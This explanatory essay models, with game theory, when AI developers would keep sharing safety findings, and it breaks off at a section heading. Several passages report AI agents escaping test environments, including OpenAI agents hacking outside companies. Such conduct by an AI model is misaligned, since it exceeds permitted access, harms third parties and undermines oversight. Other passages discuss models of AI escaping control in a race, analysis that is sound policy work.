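# When cooperation among AI developers is stable: dominance, assortment and repetition in sharing safety information

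## What AI developers can share, and how the choice is modelled

AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. A small number of them work on the most capable models of the day, called frontier models, and compete hard for customers, staff and investors. They learn things that would help a competitor avoid doing harm, such as wording that gets a model past its safeguards or how a model broke out of its test environment. A developer may gain by keeping such findings to itself, even though every developer would be better off if all of them shared. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to work out when sharing would last.

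The best-known model of such a conflict is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story. In it, each of two prisoners does better by confessing, whatever the other does. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, applied this kind of reasoning to AI companies and argued that competition could push them to spend less on safety than they would like. Journalists at Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), used the label for a related problem, whether any one company can risk slowing down alone. That choice is separate from sharing findings, since a company could do either without the other.

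### The developers and their findings

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the members of the Forum, an industry non-profit, as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) lists the signatories of a voluntary White House accord of September 2026 as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, which is mainly a chip company. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists SpaceX instead of xAI. None of these lists includes a Chinese developer.

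Safety information means findings that help others avoid harm from AI. A developer gives up more by sharing some kinds than others.

Test results show what a model can do and how it misbehaves, for instance whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. Sharing them takes staff time and may expose a problem the sharer has not solved, but the receiver learns what to look for in its own models. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, adds that joint testing reveals blind spots specific to one company.

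Incident reports describe what went wrong in use or in testing. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios. A report like that embarrasses the developer that shares it and may cause it legal trouble, but it lets the receiver repair its own test environment before the same thing happens there. This benefit is real, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that models reached beyond the environments meant to hold them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

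The weaknesses developers discover include jailbreaks, which are inputs that defeat a model's safeguards, and openings for data poisoning, which is the planting of harmful material in training data. A developer that shares a weakness tells a competitor how to attack the developer's own product, and the competitor can check whether the same attack works on its model.

A developer that shares a remedy, meaning a fix for a safety problem, gives up a selling point, and the receiver gets protection without paying for the research. A remedy can also improve the receiver's product in ways largely unrelated to safety. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers intended it as a safety technique, and it made the commercial chatbot possible.

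Facts about unreleased models are probably the most sensitive information a developer can share. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades. Rivals learn from such a disclosure how far ahead the developer is, and they gain time to prepare.

Sharing any kind of safety information carries some risks. Felstead points out that companies may avoid working together because of the mere possibility of action under antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, even where their fears are not well founded. The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value if participants expect it to bring regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. It is hard to tell from outside how much the competitive motive matters.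 The LessWrong post draws on conversations with current and former staff, and its author is confident that the leading companies keep some safety research internal but much less confident about why. Lack of time to write up the research may explain most of it.

Developers also have good reasons not to make findings public. A working jailbreak on a public website helps attackers at least as much as defenders. "Sharing" will therefore mean passing a finding to another developer, whether or not it is also published.

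### The running example

Two developers, A and B, each have a finding that the other lacks. Each must decide whether to share it or withhold it, without knowing what the other has decided. Sharing lowers the sharer's payoff by 1 and raises the other developer's by 3. If both share, each gains 3 and loses 1, which leaves 2. If neither shares, each gets 0. If A shares and B withholds, A gets −1 and B gets 3. In the table, A's payoff comes first in each cell.

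| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A withholds** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Nobody has measured these quantities for real companies, and the units are arbitrary. Each number in the table stands for everything the developer cares about, so a developer that cares about harm to the public would have different numbers from one that wants only profit. Askell and colleagues often assume that companies want only profit. They do not find this plausible, but it gives them a worst case to reason from.

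Game theorists have a name for each of the four results. The temptation (T) is what a player gets by withholding from someone who shares, here 3. The reward (R) for mutual sharing is 2. The punishment (P) for mutual withholding is 0, and the sucker's payoff (S), for sharing with someone who withholds, is −1. Four of the five conditions that Askell and colleagues identify as favourable to cooperation amount to moving one of these numbers:

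- a larger shared upside raises R;
- lower exposure makes S less bad;
- a lower advantage from defecting reduces T;
- a larger shared downside lowers P.

Their remaining condition, high trust, leaves the payoffs alone and concerns how likely each player thinks it is that the other will cooperate.

In this example, withholding leaves A exactly 1 better off whether B shares (3 instead of 2) or not (0 instead of −1). In many prisoner's dilemmas the two gains differ, and their equality here matters later. The example also has only two players, whereas the Forum has six members. Suppose that sending a finding to all five others leaves a member 1 worse off and each recipient 3 better off. If all six share, each ends with 5 × 3 − 1 = 14. A lone withholder gets 15, so withholding still leaves a member 1 better off.

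### Dominance, equilibrium and four kinds of game

One choice dominates another if it gives a better result whatever the other players do. In the running example, withholding dominates sharing because it gives a developer 3 rather than 2 if the other shares, and 0 rather than −1 if the other withholds. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone. Mutual withholding is an equilibrium here, because a developer that switched to sharing alone would fall from 0 to −1. Mutual sharing is not, because either developer could move from 2 to 3 by switching to withholding. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone. Here it gives each developer 0, when each would get 2 if both shared.

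All of this depends on the order of the four payoffs. Small changes to the story change the order, and with it the game.

| Game | Order | Change to the running example | T, R, P, S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | None | 3, 2, 0, −1 |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | Each gains 2 more if both share | 3, 4, 0, −1 |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Sharing costs 4 instead of 1 | 3, −1, 0, −4 |
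| Harmony | R > T > S > P | The sharer gets 2 back from a safer rival | 3, 4, 0, 1 |

In the stag hunt each player prefers to cooperate if the other will, and to defect if the other will not. The name comes from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either could catch a hare alone. For developers the equivalent would be findings that are worth more in combination, such as two halves of a diagnosis. Mutual sharing is then an equilibrium, since a developer that withheld would drop from 4 to 3. So is mutual withholding. Neither choice dominates, and what a developer should do depends on what it expects of the other. (The Stanford Encyclopedia does not require T to exceed P in a stag hunt; its own example sets them equal.)

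In Deadlock, as in the prisoner's dilemma, withholding dominates, but both players prefer mutual withholding to mutual sharing. Deadlock would apply to a finding so closely tied to trade secrets that sharing it hurts the owner more than it helps the receiver.

In harmony, cooperation dominates. The version in the table supposes that a safer rival is worth something to the sharer, which is not far-fetched: in Gan's model of competing AI companies, a catastrophe that starts at any one of them destroys the commercial stake of all. Sources differ over the exact order. *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (2013) gives the one in the table, while *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* (2025) puts S above T. Cooperation dominates either way, because R exceeds T and S exceeds P. (A further order, T > R > S > P, yields the game of chicken, in which each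 player does best by doing the opposite of the other. It would fit a case where one developer's warning is enough for both.)

People usually give too little information to tell these games apart. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark built on game theory, includes a scenario in which the head of safety at one company must choose between strict safeguards and quietly looser ones while a rival makes the same choice. Strict safeguards at both companies are a "solid but not spectacular" outcome, being the only strict company is the worst outcome, and being the only loose one is the best. These rankings make looser safeguards the dominant choice, but they don't settle whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock. That depends on whether each company would rather both be strict or both be loose. Calling the developers' situation a prisoner's dilemma because each is tempted to defect leaves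 out the same information, since a prisoner's dilemma also requires that each prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

### One encounter or many, and two senses of "stable"

A game is one-shot if the players choose once and nothing they do affects any later dealings between them. In repeated play, the same players meet again and can respond to what happened before. A strategy is then a rule for what to do in every situation that might arise, such as "share the first time, and afterwards do whatever the other player did last". Repetition can add equilibria even when the payoffs in each round stay the same.

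"Stable" also has two meanings, and people arguing about cooperation sometimes switch from one to the other. The first applies to players who deliberate. For them, an arrangement is stable if it is an equilibrium, meaning that each developer has considered what the others are doing and finds that it cannot gain by deviating.

The second concerns populations and does not assume that anyone reasons about their choices. Strategies that earn more become more common, either because their users multiply, as in biology, or because others copy them. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, no rare alternative can spread against it. If a hundred developers pair off at random, and 99 share while one withholds, the withholder always meets a sharer and earns 3. A sharer earns 2 when paired with another sharer and −1 when paired with the withholder, about 1.97 on average, so withholding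 spreads. If instead 99 withhold and one shares, the sharer earns −1 while the withholders average slightly above 0, so sharing dies out.

With random pairing, both senses of stability favour withholding. They can give different results when pairing is not random, because a strategy's success in a population depends on whom its users tend to meet, whereas a deliberating player considers what it would gain by changing its own choice while the other's stays fixed. As in the population model, companies do imitate one another and unsuccessful ones disappear, but with only half a dozen developers, one firm's luck or one executive's convictions could outweigh a strategy's average success.

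People disagree about how these ideas apply to AI developers. On the dominance view, a developer in a single encounter should withhold information because it does better that way whether or not its rival shares. On the assurance view, the real payoffs are closer to those of a stag hunt or harmony, so the obstacle is developers' lack of confidence in one another. The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober argues that cooperation can win even in a prisoner's dilemma if similar agents meet often enough. A more disputed claim is that expecting a similar rival to reason as it does gives a developer a reason to share. Others appeal to repetition and reputation, arguing that sharing now benefits a developer because others will treat it better later. Those who stress verification hold that such rewards work only if withholding is discovered soon enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg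 and Koh, 2026) supports this worry with a model of two firms choosing how fast to develop AI, in which restraint is harder to sustain when each can hide its latest capabilities for a time.

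## The dominance argument: in a single encounter, withholding pays

Suppose developer A has found a jailbreak that works on most chatbots, and developer B has found a way to spot poisoned training data. They will deal with each other only once. With the payoffs of the running example, withholding leaves A 1 better off whether or not B shares, so A doesn't need to know what B will do. The same reasoning applies to B. Both withhold and get 0, though each would have got 2 if both had shared.

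The argument holds despite its poor result, because A chooses only a row of the table and B chooses only a column. A cannot choose between "both share" and "both withhold", and in each column the lower row is better for A. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a common view is that individual and group rationality conflict here, so a group can do badly even when every member chooses correctly.

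The argument requires few assumptions. Each player needs to know only its own payoffs, so A can ignore whether B is rational and what B stands to gain. A doesn't have to be selfish either. Two developers that cared only about preventing a catastrophe could face the same dilemma if each believed the world would be safer with itself in the lead, and so counted any help to its rival as a loss. The objection that a decent company would share doesn't refute the argument, because the payoffs are meant to include everything A cares about. If A values decency at more than 1, the payoffs in the table are wrong and A is in a different game.

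Mutual sharing can fail even if only one developer is tempted to withhold. Suppose B gains 2 more from mutual sharing, as in the stag hunt, so that B would share if A did. A's payoffs are unchanged, so A still withholds. If B knows A's payoffs and expects A to act on them, as this version of the argument requires, B withholds too, because sharing alone would leave it with −1.

### Why beliefs and promises change nothing

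Let p be the probability, in A's estimation, that B will share. A's expected payoffs are then:

- from sharing, 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1;
- from withholding, 3p + 0 × (1 − p) = 3p.

Withholding has an expected payoff 1 higher than sharing, whatever p is. If p = 1/2, for example, A expects 1.5 from withholding and 0.5 from sharing. In any prisoner's dilemma, the advantage of withholding is p(T − R) + (1 − p)(P − S). This is a weighted average of two positive numbers, so it can vary with p but is always positive.

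Trust can therefore change A's decision only if something else has made sharing the better reply to at least one of B's choices. Askell and colleagues count high trust among the conditions that favour cooperation, and they compare expected payoffs in a similar way to the comparison above. But as long as the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, more trust raises A's expected payoff from withholding as well as from sharing. In the running example, it raises both equally.

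An advance agreement to share may not help if nothing enforces it. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, studied messages that bind nobody and have no direct effect on payoffs, and proposed two tests of whether to believe them. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if, once the listener believes it, the speaker has a reason to carry it out. A promise to work hard fails both tests in their example of two partners who each choose high or low effort. Both get 7 if both work hard and 6 if neither does, while a lone slacker gets 8 and the hard worker 5. This is the running example with a smaller gift, since effort lowers a partner's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2.

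A promise by A to share does not help them either. B's finding is worth 3 to A whether or not A shares, so A wants B to believe the promise even if A does not mean it. If B is completely convinced, A still gains 1 by breaking the promise, and B still gains 1 by withholding. The same problem arises in the *GT-HarmBench* scenario about lax safeguards, because the joint standard that the two safety leads are negotiating is only informal.

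A promise can change A's choice if breaking it carries a large enough penalty. If A has promised to share and faces a penalty of 1.5 for withholding, then withholding brings it 1.5 when B shares and −1.5 when B withholds. Sharing brings 2 and −1, so A shares. Any penalty above 1 has this effect, but someone has to notice the breach, which is hard when only A knows that the finding exists.

Promises can increase cooperation even when they are non-binding, contrary to the theory. In *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, Duffy and Feltovich (2000) had students play a prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds, with a new partner each time. Players got 70 points each if both cooperated and 40 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 80 and the partner 10. Each point gave a 1% chance of winning a dollar. Players cooperated 22% of the time without messages, and 40% of the time when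 one member of each pair could first announce an intended move without being bound by it.

That is a large effect for messages that should have had none. Farrell and Rabin had already suggested that, for moderate stakes, people often behave as if they want to cooperate provided the other person does, which means that they care about something besides the money. The experiment therefore casts doubt on the assumption that payoffs are purely financial, not on the logic of dominance. But it is weak evidence about companies, because most choices were still defections and a firm with billions at stake may be less inclined to keep its word than a student playing for a dollar.

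### Many developers

With more than two developers, firms can be tempted to withhold even where two firms would not have been. Suppose one of five firms shares safety information. It gives up 1 and produces a total benefit of 3, split evenly among all five firms, including itself. The benefit might be public confidence in AI products, which helps every firm no matter who earned it. Each firm receives 3/5 = 0.6, so the sharer gives up 1 and gets back 0.6.

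| Other firms that share | Payoff from sharing | Payoff from withholding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.4 |

Withholding is better by 0.4 in every row. All five firms therefore withhold and get 0, when all could have had 2.

Economists call this a public goods game. The sharer gives up 1 and gets back 3 divided by the number of firms. With two firms it gets back 1.5 and comes out ahead, with three it breaks even, and with four or more it loses. But a firm that shares a working jailbreak, as in the earlier example with the Forum's six members, gets nothing back from sharing it and loses the full 1 however many rivals it has.

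Dominance can fail if a benefit arrives only once enough firms take part. Suppose a pooled record of incidents is useless with fewer than three contributors and worth 3 to every firm once it has three. A firm that expects exactly two others to contribute gets 2 by joining them and 0 by staying out. In one equilibrium, three firms contribute and the other two use the record without contributing. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that in a large group, such as an electorate, hardly anyone can expect to make the difference, so defection "almost dominates". That expectation would be much more plausible among half a dozen AI developers.

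### How researchers have applied the argument to AI

The best-known applications concern how fast or how carefully to build AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) is an early one. It models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

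Suppose no team knows any capabilities, even its own. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win. But the team already has a 1 in n chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, the reduction adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If μ is at least as large as en, every team chooses total safety.

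When μ and enmity e both equal 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team's expected payoff is 1/4, compared with 1/2 if both had chosen full safety. With five teams, the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the chance of disaster to zero. Each team's best safety level depends on what the others choose, so this race to the bottom is not a case of strict dominance.

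Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds, whether each team learns only its own capability or both capabilities are public. A test report on an unreleased model can reveal a developer's capabilities as well as how to prevent harm, so sharing such a report could in principle make a race worse.

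Askell and colleagues considered AI companies competing in a market, where each company either invests an acceptable amount in responsible development or invests less to move faster. They assumed that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, and argued that customers, courts and regulators may put too little pressure on the companies to offset it. Each company can then gain by cutting its investment, but if all do so, they keep roughly the same places in the race and their products are riskier.

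Their claim is deliberately weaker than dominance. They adapted a standard definition of a collective action problem, in which each party gains by defecting "regardless of what others do", replacing those words with "given what we expect others will do". They also asked why drug companies, which have strong reasons to hurry, do not race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible explanation was that liability, regulation and market pressure make safety failures expensive for the firm responsible. They left open whether AI companies would end up in such a race, and acknowledged that being second is often an advantage.

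*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country will build AGI and receive a payoff of A, while the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of building AGI. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c because of the added risk of catastrophe.

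Despite the title, these assumptions produce a prisoner's dilemma only when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, meaning that the expected gain from getting ahead outweighs the added risk. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the expected gain is 0.25 × 8 = 2. With c at 1, the payoffs T, R, P and S are 7, 6, 5 and 3, and accelerating dominates. With c at 3, they are 5, 6, 3 and 1, so the game is a stag hunt and mutual restraint is an equilibrium.

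Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium however large c becomes. One accelerating country is enough to impose the whole cost on both, so a country that expects its rival to accelerate loses no safety by accelerating too. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this would change if two accelerating countries created more risk than one. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also starts from a single encounter between the United States and China, in which mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium.

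None of these models includes a decision to hand over a safety finding. Extending them to sharing is plausible, because a developer that wants to win has a reason to withhold a remedy that would let a rival be just as safe while giving up less speed. But the extension isn't automatic. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster leaves every team with a payoff of 0, so unless enmity is at its maximum, a team gains something when a rival that is going to win anyway becomes safer.

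The case for withholding depends on three premises, all of them disputed:

- The payoffs have the order of a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, deny this for states racing to build superintelligence and call their situation a trust dilemma; a harm that fell on every AI developer could change the order for companies too.
- Each developer's choice is independent of the other's. The calculation above used the same p whether A shared or withheld, which would be wrong if sharers tended to meet sharers, and arguably also if A's own decision were evidence of what a similar developer would do.
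- The encounter has no sequel, so B cannot reward or punish A afterwards. Askell and colleagues suggest that very rapid progress would bring AI development closer to this condition, whereas Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat of future racing can support restraint in the present.

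## The assurance view: the payoffs may not form a dilemma

Withholding dominates only if the payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma, and several writers on AI deny that they are. They think a developer that was sure its rivals would show restraint would want to do the same. Nearly all of this work is about whether to build very powerful AI, so the argument needs some adapting before it applies to sharing findings.

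### A threshold for building alone

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 LessWrong post by the philosophy lecturer Vaughn Papenhausen, gives a simple version of this view. Two players, who could be companies or countries, each choose whether to build superintelligent AI, which is AI far more capable than people. If neither builds, both get 0. A builder that keeps control of its AI wins W, and its rival loses the same amount. With probability d the builder loses control, and then both players lose D. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the first AI matters.

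If A is certain that B will not build, A's expected payoff is (1 − d)W − dD from building and 0 from refraining. Building is therefore better for A only if (1 − d)W > dD, that is, if d < W/(W + D).

The threshold is 10% if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Hunter Ash, whom Papenhausen was answering, had put the threshold "well north of 50%", which would require losing control to be less bad than winning is good.

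If B does build, A should build as well, at any d below 1. Staying out wouldn't make A any safer, because in this model one builder creates as much risk as two, and A would give up its even chance of winning. With W at 1 and D at 9, A's payoffs are:

| | d = 5% | d = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Only A builds (T) | 0.5 | −1 |
| Neither builds (R) | 0 | 0 |
| Both build (P) | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| Only B builds (S) | −1.4 | −2.6 |

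The game is a prisoner's dilemma at 5% and a stag hunt at 20%. How bad it would be for A to lose the race doesn't affect the threshold between the two, because A cannot lose a race that B has not entered. Fear of losing is therefore a reason for A to build only if A expects B to build.

Much depends on the assumption that a second builder adds no danger. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, varied this assumption in a game about whether to let AI systems design their own, better successors. Going ahead is worth 1 to the player that does it and causes expected damage of r to both players. If both go ahead and the damage adds up, each suffers 2r. The game is then a deadlock at r = 1/4, since both players go ahead and are better off than if both had abstained. At r = 3/4 it is a prisoner's dilemma. At r = 3/2 abstaining dominates even for a player that cares nothing for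 the other, because the expected harm to that player from going ahead exceeds the benefit.

The damage might not add up, because such projects may either always end in disaster or never do, and nobody knows which. In that case, r = 3/2 gives a stag hunt. Conitzer thinks the right model is probably somewhere between this one and one in which the damage adds up.

The same change also affects the result in Papenhausen's model. Suppose each AI could independently escape control and cause the catastrophe, regardless of which came first. With D still nine times W, the game would be a stag hunt only when d was between 10% and one ninth (about 11%). Above that, refraining would dominate, and a player's own interest would not conflict with the common one. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) takes a similar view, that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly". An earlier essay in Time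 gave the reason that the AI itself may win the race.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either pause or race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if a racing state wins. In a winner-takes-all contest between evenly matched states, with little uncertainty about the technology, the paper's formulas make racing the only equilibrium if the harm from catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both equilibria. Above that, each state pauses whatever the other does.

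Suppose one state is far enough ahead to win nine times in ten if both make the same choice, and a catastrophe would be twice as bad as a safe win would be good. The leader pauses, but the laggard races because cutting corners is its best hope of catching up. The laggard would race even if it were assured that the leader had paused.

### From building to sharing

None of these works deals with the sharing of safety findings. What follows extends their reasoning and is not a result of theirs.

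Suppose B is heading for an accident that would also harm A, and A has a finding that would prevent it. Sharing the finding still lowers A's payoff by 1, but it spares A its share of the harm, whether or not B shares anything in return. If that share is greater than 1, sharing dominates. If it is 2, the payoffs are those of the harmony game described earlier.

More realistically, a finding makes an accident less likely. If A would lose 20 from an accident at B and 1 from sharing a finding, a finding that cuts the accident's probability by 6 percentage points saves A 1.2 on average, so it is worth sharing. A finding that cuts it by 2 points saves only 0.4, so it isn't. But if A has five such rivals and can warn them all for the same total loss of 1, the second finding saves about 2 and is worth sharing. Extra firms therefore make sharing more attractive here, which is the opposite of their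 effect in the public goods game.

An accident at one developer can create political pressure on the others. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Modal Labs, the immediate harm was to those companies and to OpenAI, which paused its own model training, according to Axios. But in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, Gottheimer (2026), a member of the US Congress, cited escapes by OpenAI and Anthropic models as grounds for mandatory rules for AI in general. State legislators treated similar incidents as a warning about the whole industry in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026).

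This is evidence that some of the harm from an accident is shared, but nobody has shown that the shared harm is large enough to justify sharing safety information. New rules harm only a developer that doesn't want them, and Semafor reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has called for government oversight. A may also gain customers who leave B after an accident. If those customers are worth 1.5 to A, the accident has to lower A's payoff by more than 2.5 in other ways before preventing it justifies sharing.

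A stag hunt arises when findings are useful only if both developers share. Mutual sharing then gives each developer 2 and a lone sharer gets −1, as before, but a developer that withholds gets 0 whatever the other does. If p is the probability that B shares, A's expected payoff from sharing is still 3p − 1, but its payoff from withholding is now 0 instead of 3p. A therefore does better by sharing if p is greater than one third.

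That condition is fairly easy to meet. Game theorists call an option in a stag hunt risk dominant if it is the better choice for more than half of the possible beliefs about what the other player will do, a definition used in *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (2026). Sharing is risk dominant because it is the better choice for two thirds of those beliefs. A developer that has no idea what its rival will do, and so sets p at 1/2, should share.

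It is unclear how many findings are like this. Two halves of a diagnosis may not qualify, because a developer that receives the other half without sharing its own has the whole diagnosis. The benefit has to depend on both developers acting. For example, an attacker might move to B's chatbot when A's blocks him, and back again when B's does, so that neither company can stop him until both know what to look for. An intermediary could also create this condition by releasing findings only once both developers had submitted theirs, though it would need to check that neither had submitted something worthless. An ordinary jailbreak report does not qualify, because the receiver can use it at once without sharing anything in return.

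### Disagreement about danger and the value of winning

Whether the players are in a stag hunt depends on what each believes and wants, and they may differ. Suppose D is still nine times W, but A puts the chance of losing control at 20% and B puts it at 5%. A would refrain if B did, but B builds regardless, so A builds too if it knows this. A voluntary agreement therefore holds only if even its least worried member is worried enough to refrain when the others do.

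The heads of AI companies give different estimates of the chance of extinction. In Noema's *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says these range from 10% to 50%. Papenhausen notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have given figures of at least 10%, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that the chance is "not zero". The formal models mostly leave these differences out. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and benefits, and Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to future work.

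Evidence can bring A's and B's estimates together, and sharing test results would be one way to supply it. Alarming results might move B above the threshold, but reassuring ones might move A below it, and then both would want to build.

Some people also value winning very highly. A commenter on Papenhausen's post pointed out that a winner might shape the entire future to its own values, which could make W as large as D or larger. The commenter added that building quickly might let an individual leader live more or less indefinitely instead of dying of old age. Papenhausen replied that few government decision-makers think about life extension, but conceded that the heads of AI companies might. If W equals D, the threshold rises to 50%, and most of the estimates above fall below it.

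An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes the related objection that states will race even when catastrophe is likely, because the winner keeps the prize while everyone shares the risk of extinction. But the article compares racing with guaranteed defeat, which assumes that the other side is already racing. A player in a stag hunt would race then too. The objection also requires that a state would race even if it knew its rival had stopped, which is much harder to defend when the risk is high.

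Rivalry has a similar effect on sharing. Suppose A's finding is worth 3 to B, and A counts half of that as its own loss. Sharing then lowers A's payoff by 2.5 when B benefits, so the harm from a preventable accident has to exceed 2.5 instead of 1 for A to share. Where findings are useful only if both share, A's payoff from mutual sharing falls from 2 to 0.5, and A needs to be two thirds sure that B will share instead of one third.

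### Why assurance becomes the main problem

Even if everyone prefers mutual restraint, a stag hunt can settle on the equilibrium where no one shows restraint. Conitzer compares the players to neighbours in a duplex that may be so flammable that a single candle would burn it down. Neither would light candles if living there alone, but if one neighbour lights them anyway, the other gains no safety by sitting in the dark. Conitzer suggests that people could reach this absurd position by habit, if they had always lit tiny candles safely and kept lighting candles when only large ones were for sale. Similarly, AI developers are used to everyone pushing ahead and expect it to continue.

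In the building game, A should break the habit and refrain if the probability that B refrains is greater than (1 − d)W/(dD). If D is nine times W, A must be about 90% confident that B will refrain when d is 11%, 44% when d is 20%, and 11% when d is 50%. Restraint is therefore an equilibrium just past the threshold, but a very fragile one.

Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic. They argue that the dangers of a race to superintelligence make mutual restraint so much better than mutual racing that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. The printed table gives a lone cooperator 2 and a lone defector 0, which would make cooperation dominant, but these two numbers seem to be swapped. If a lone cooperator instead gets 0 and a lone defector gets 2, a state should cooperate when it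 thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will. Their conclusion is right for payoffs like these, but it doesn't hold for a developer that puts the risk only slightly above its threshold.

Public statements from AI companies and their employees fit the assurance view, but they would also fit a prisoner's dilemma. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development should that become necessary. Anthropic, quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, said that a meaningful pause would require several leading developers to stop under the same conditions and each to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Players in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome a verified pause, because they too prefer mutual cooperation to mutual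 defection. Russell told Noema that a company that stopped alone would go out of business, but this doesn't distinguish the games either, because stopping alone is the worst outcome in both. Distinguishing them would require knowing whether a company that was certain its rivals had stopped would stop too.

If a developer would stop once it believed its rival would too, information can be enough to secure cooperation, which would take penalties in a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to refrain is then what Farrell and Rabin call self-committing, because once B believes A and refrains, A does best by keeping its word. The promise still isn't self-signalling, because a developer that secretly means to build also gains if its rival holds back. In the 20% case above, such a developer gets −1 if its rival believes the promise and −1.8 if the rival doesn't. B therefore has reason to want evidence of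 what A is doing, even when both would honour an agreement they trusted.

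## The assortment argument: cooperation can win when similar agents meet

Suppose the payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, so that no assurance would make sharing the better choice for a developer in a single encounter. Sharing could still spread through a population of developers if sharers tended to meet other sharers. This argument comes from biology, and Elliott Sober set it out in *Three Differences between Deliberation and Evolution* (1998).

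Sober was criticising how biologists predict which trait natural selection will favour. They ask which trait a rational creature would choose if it wanted to survive and leave descendants, a habit Sober calls the heuristic of personification. It works well for many traits. For example, a zebra that could choose its speed would choose to run fast, and selection favours fast zebras.

The heuristic can fail in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. If dominance is the right rule, a rational player defects. Selection, however, depends on how well each type does on average with the partners it actually meets. If cooperators mostly meet cooperators, they can do better on average than defectors, and selection then favours the trait that the rational player would have rejected. Sober kept the conclusion conditional. Some theories of rational choice don't always accept dominance reasoning, and if one of those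 is right, the rational player might cooperate too.

Sober calls the two traits altruism and selfishness, which can mislead because altruism in the everyday sense is about motives. Sober's earlier paper *What Is Evolutionary Altruism?* (1988) separates this from the evolutionary sense, in which an organism is altruistic if its behaviour helps others to survive and reproduce while reducing its own chances of doing so. The organism needs no motives at all. A developer that shared a finding because its lawyers insisted would be an altruist in this sense if sharing left it worse off and its rival better off.

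### The condition for sharing to do better

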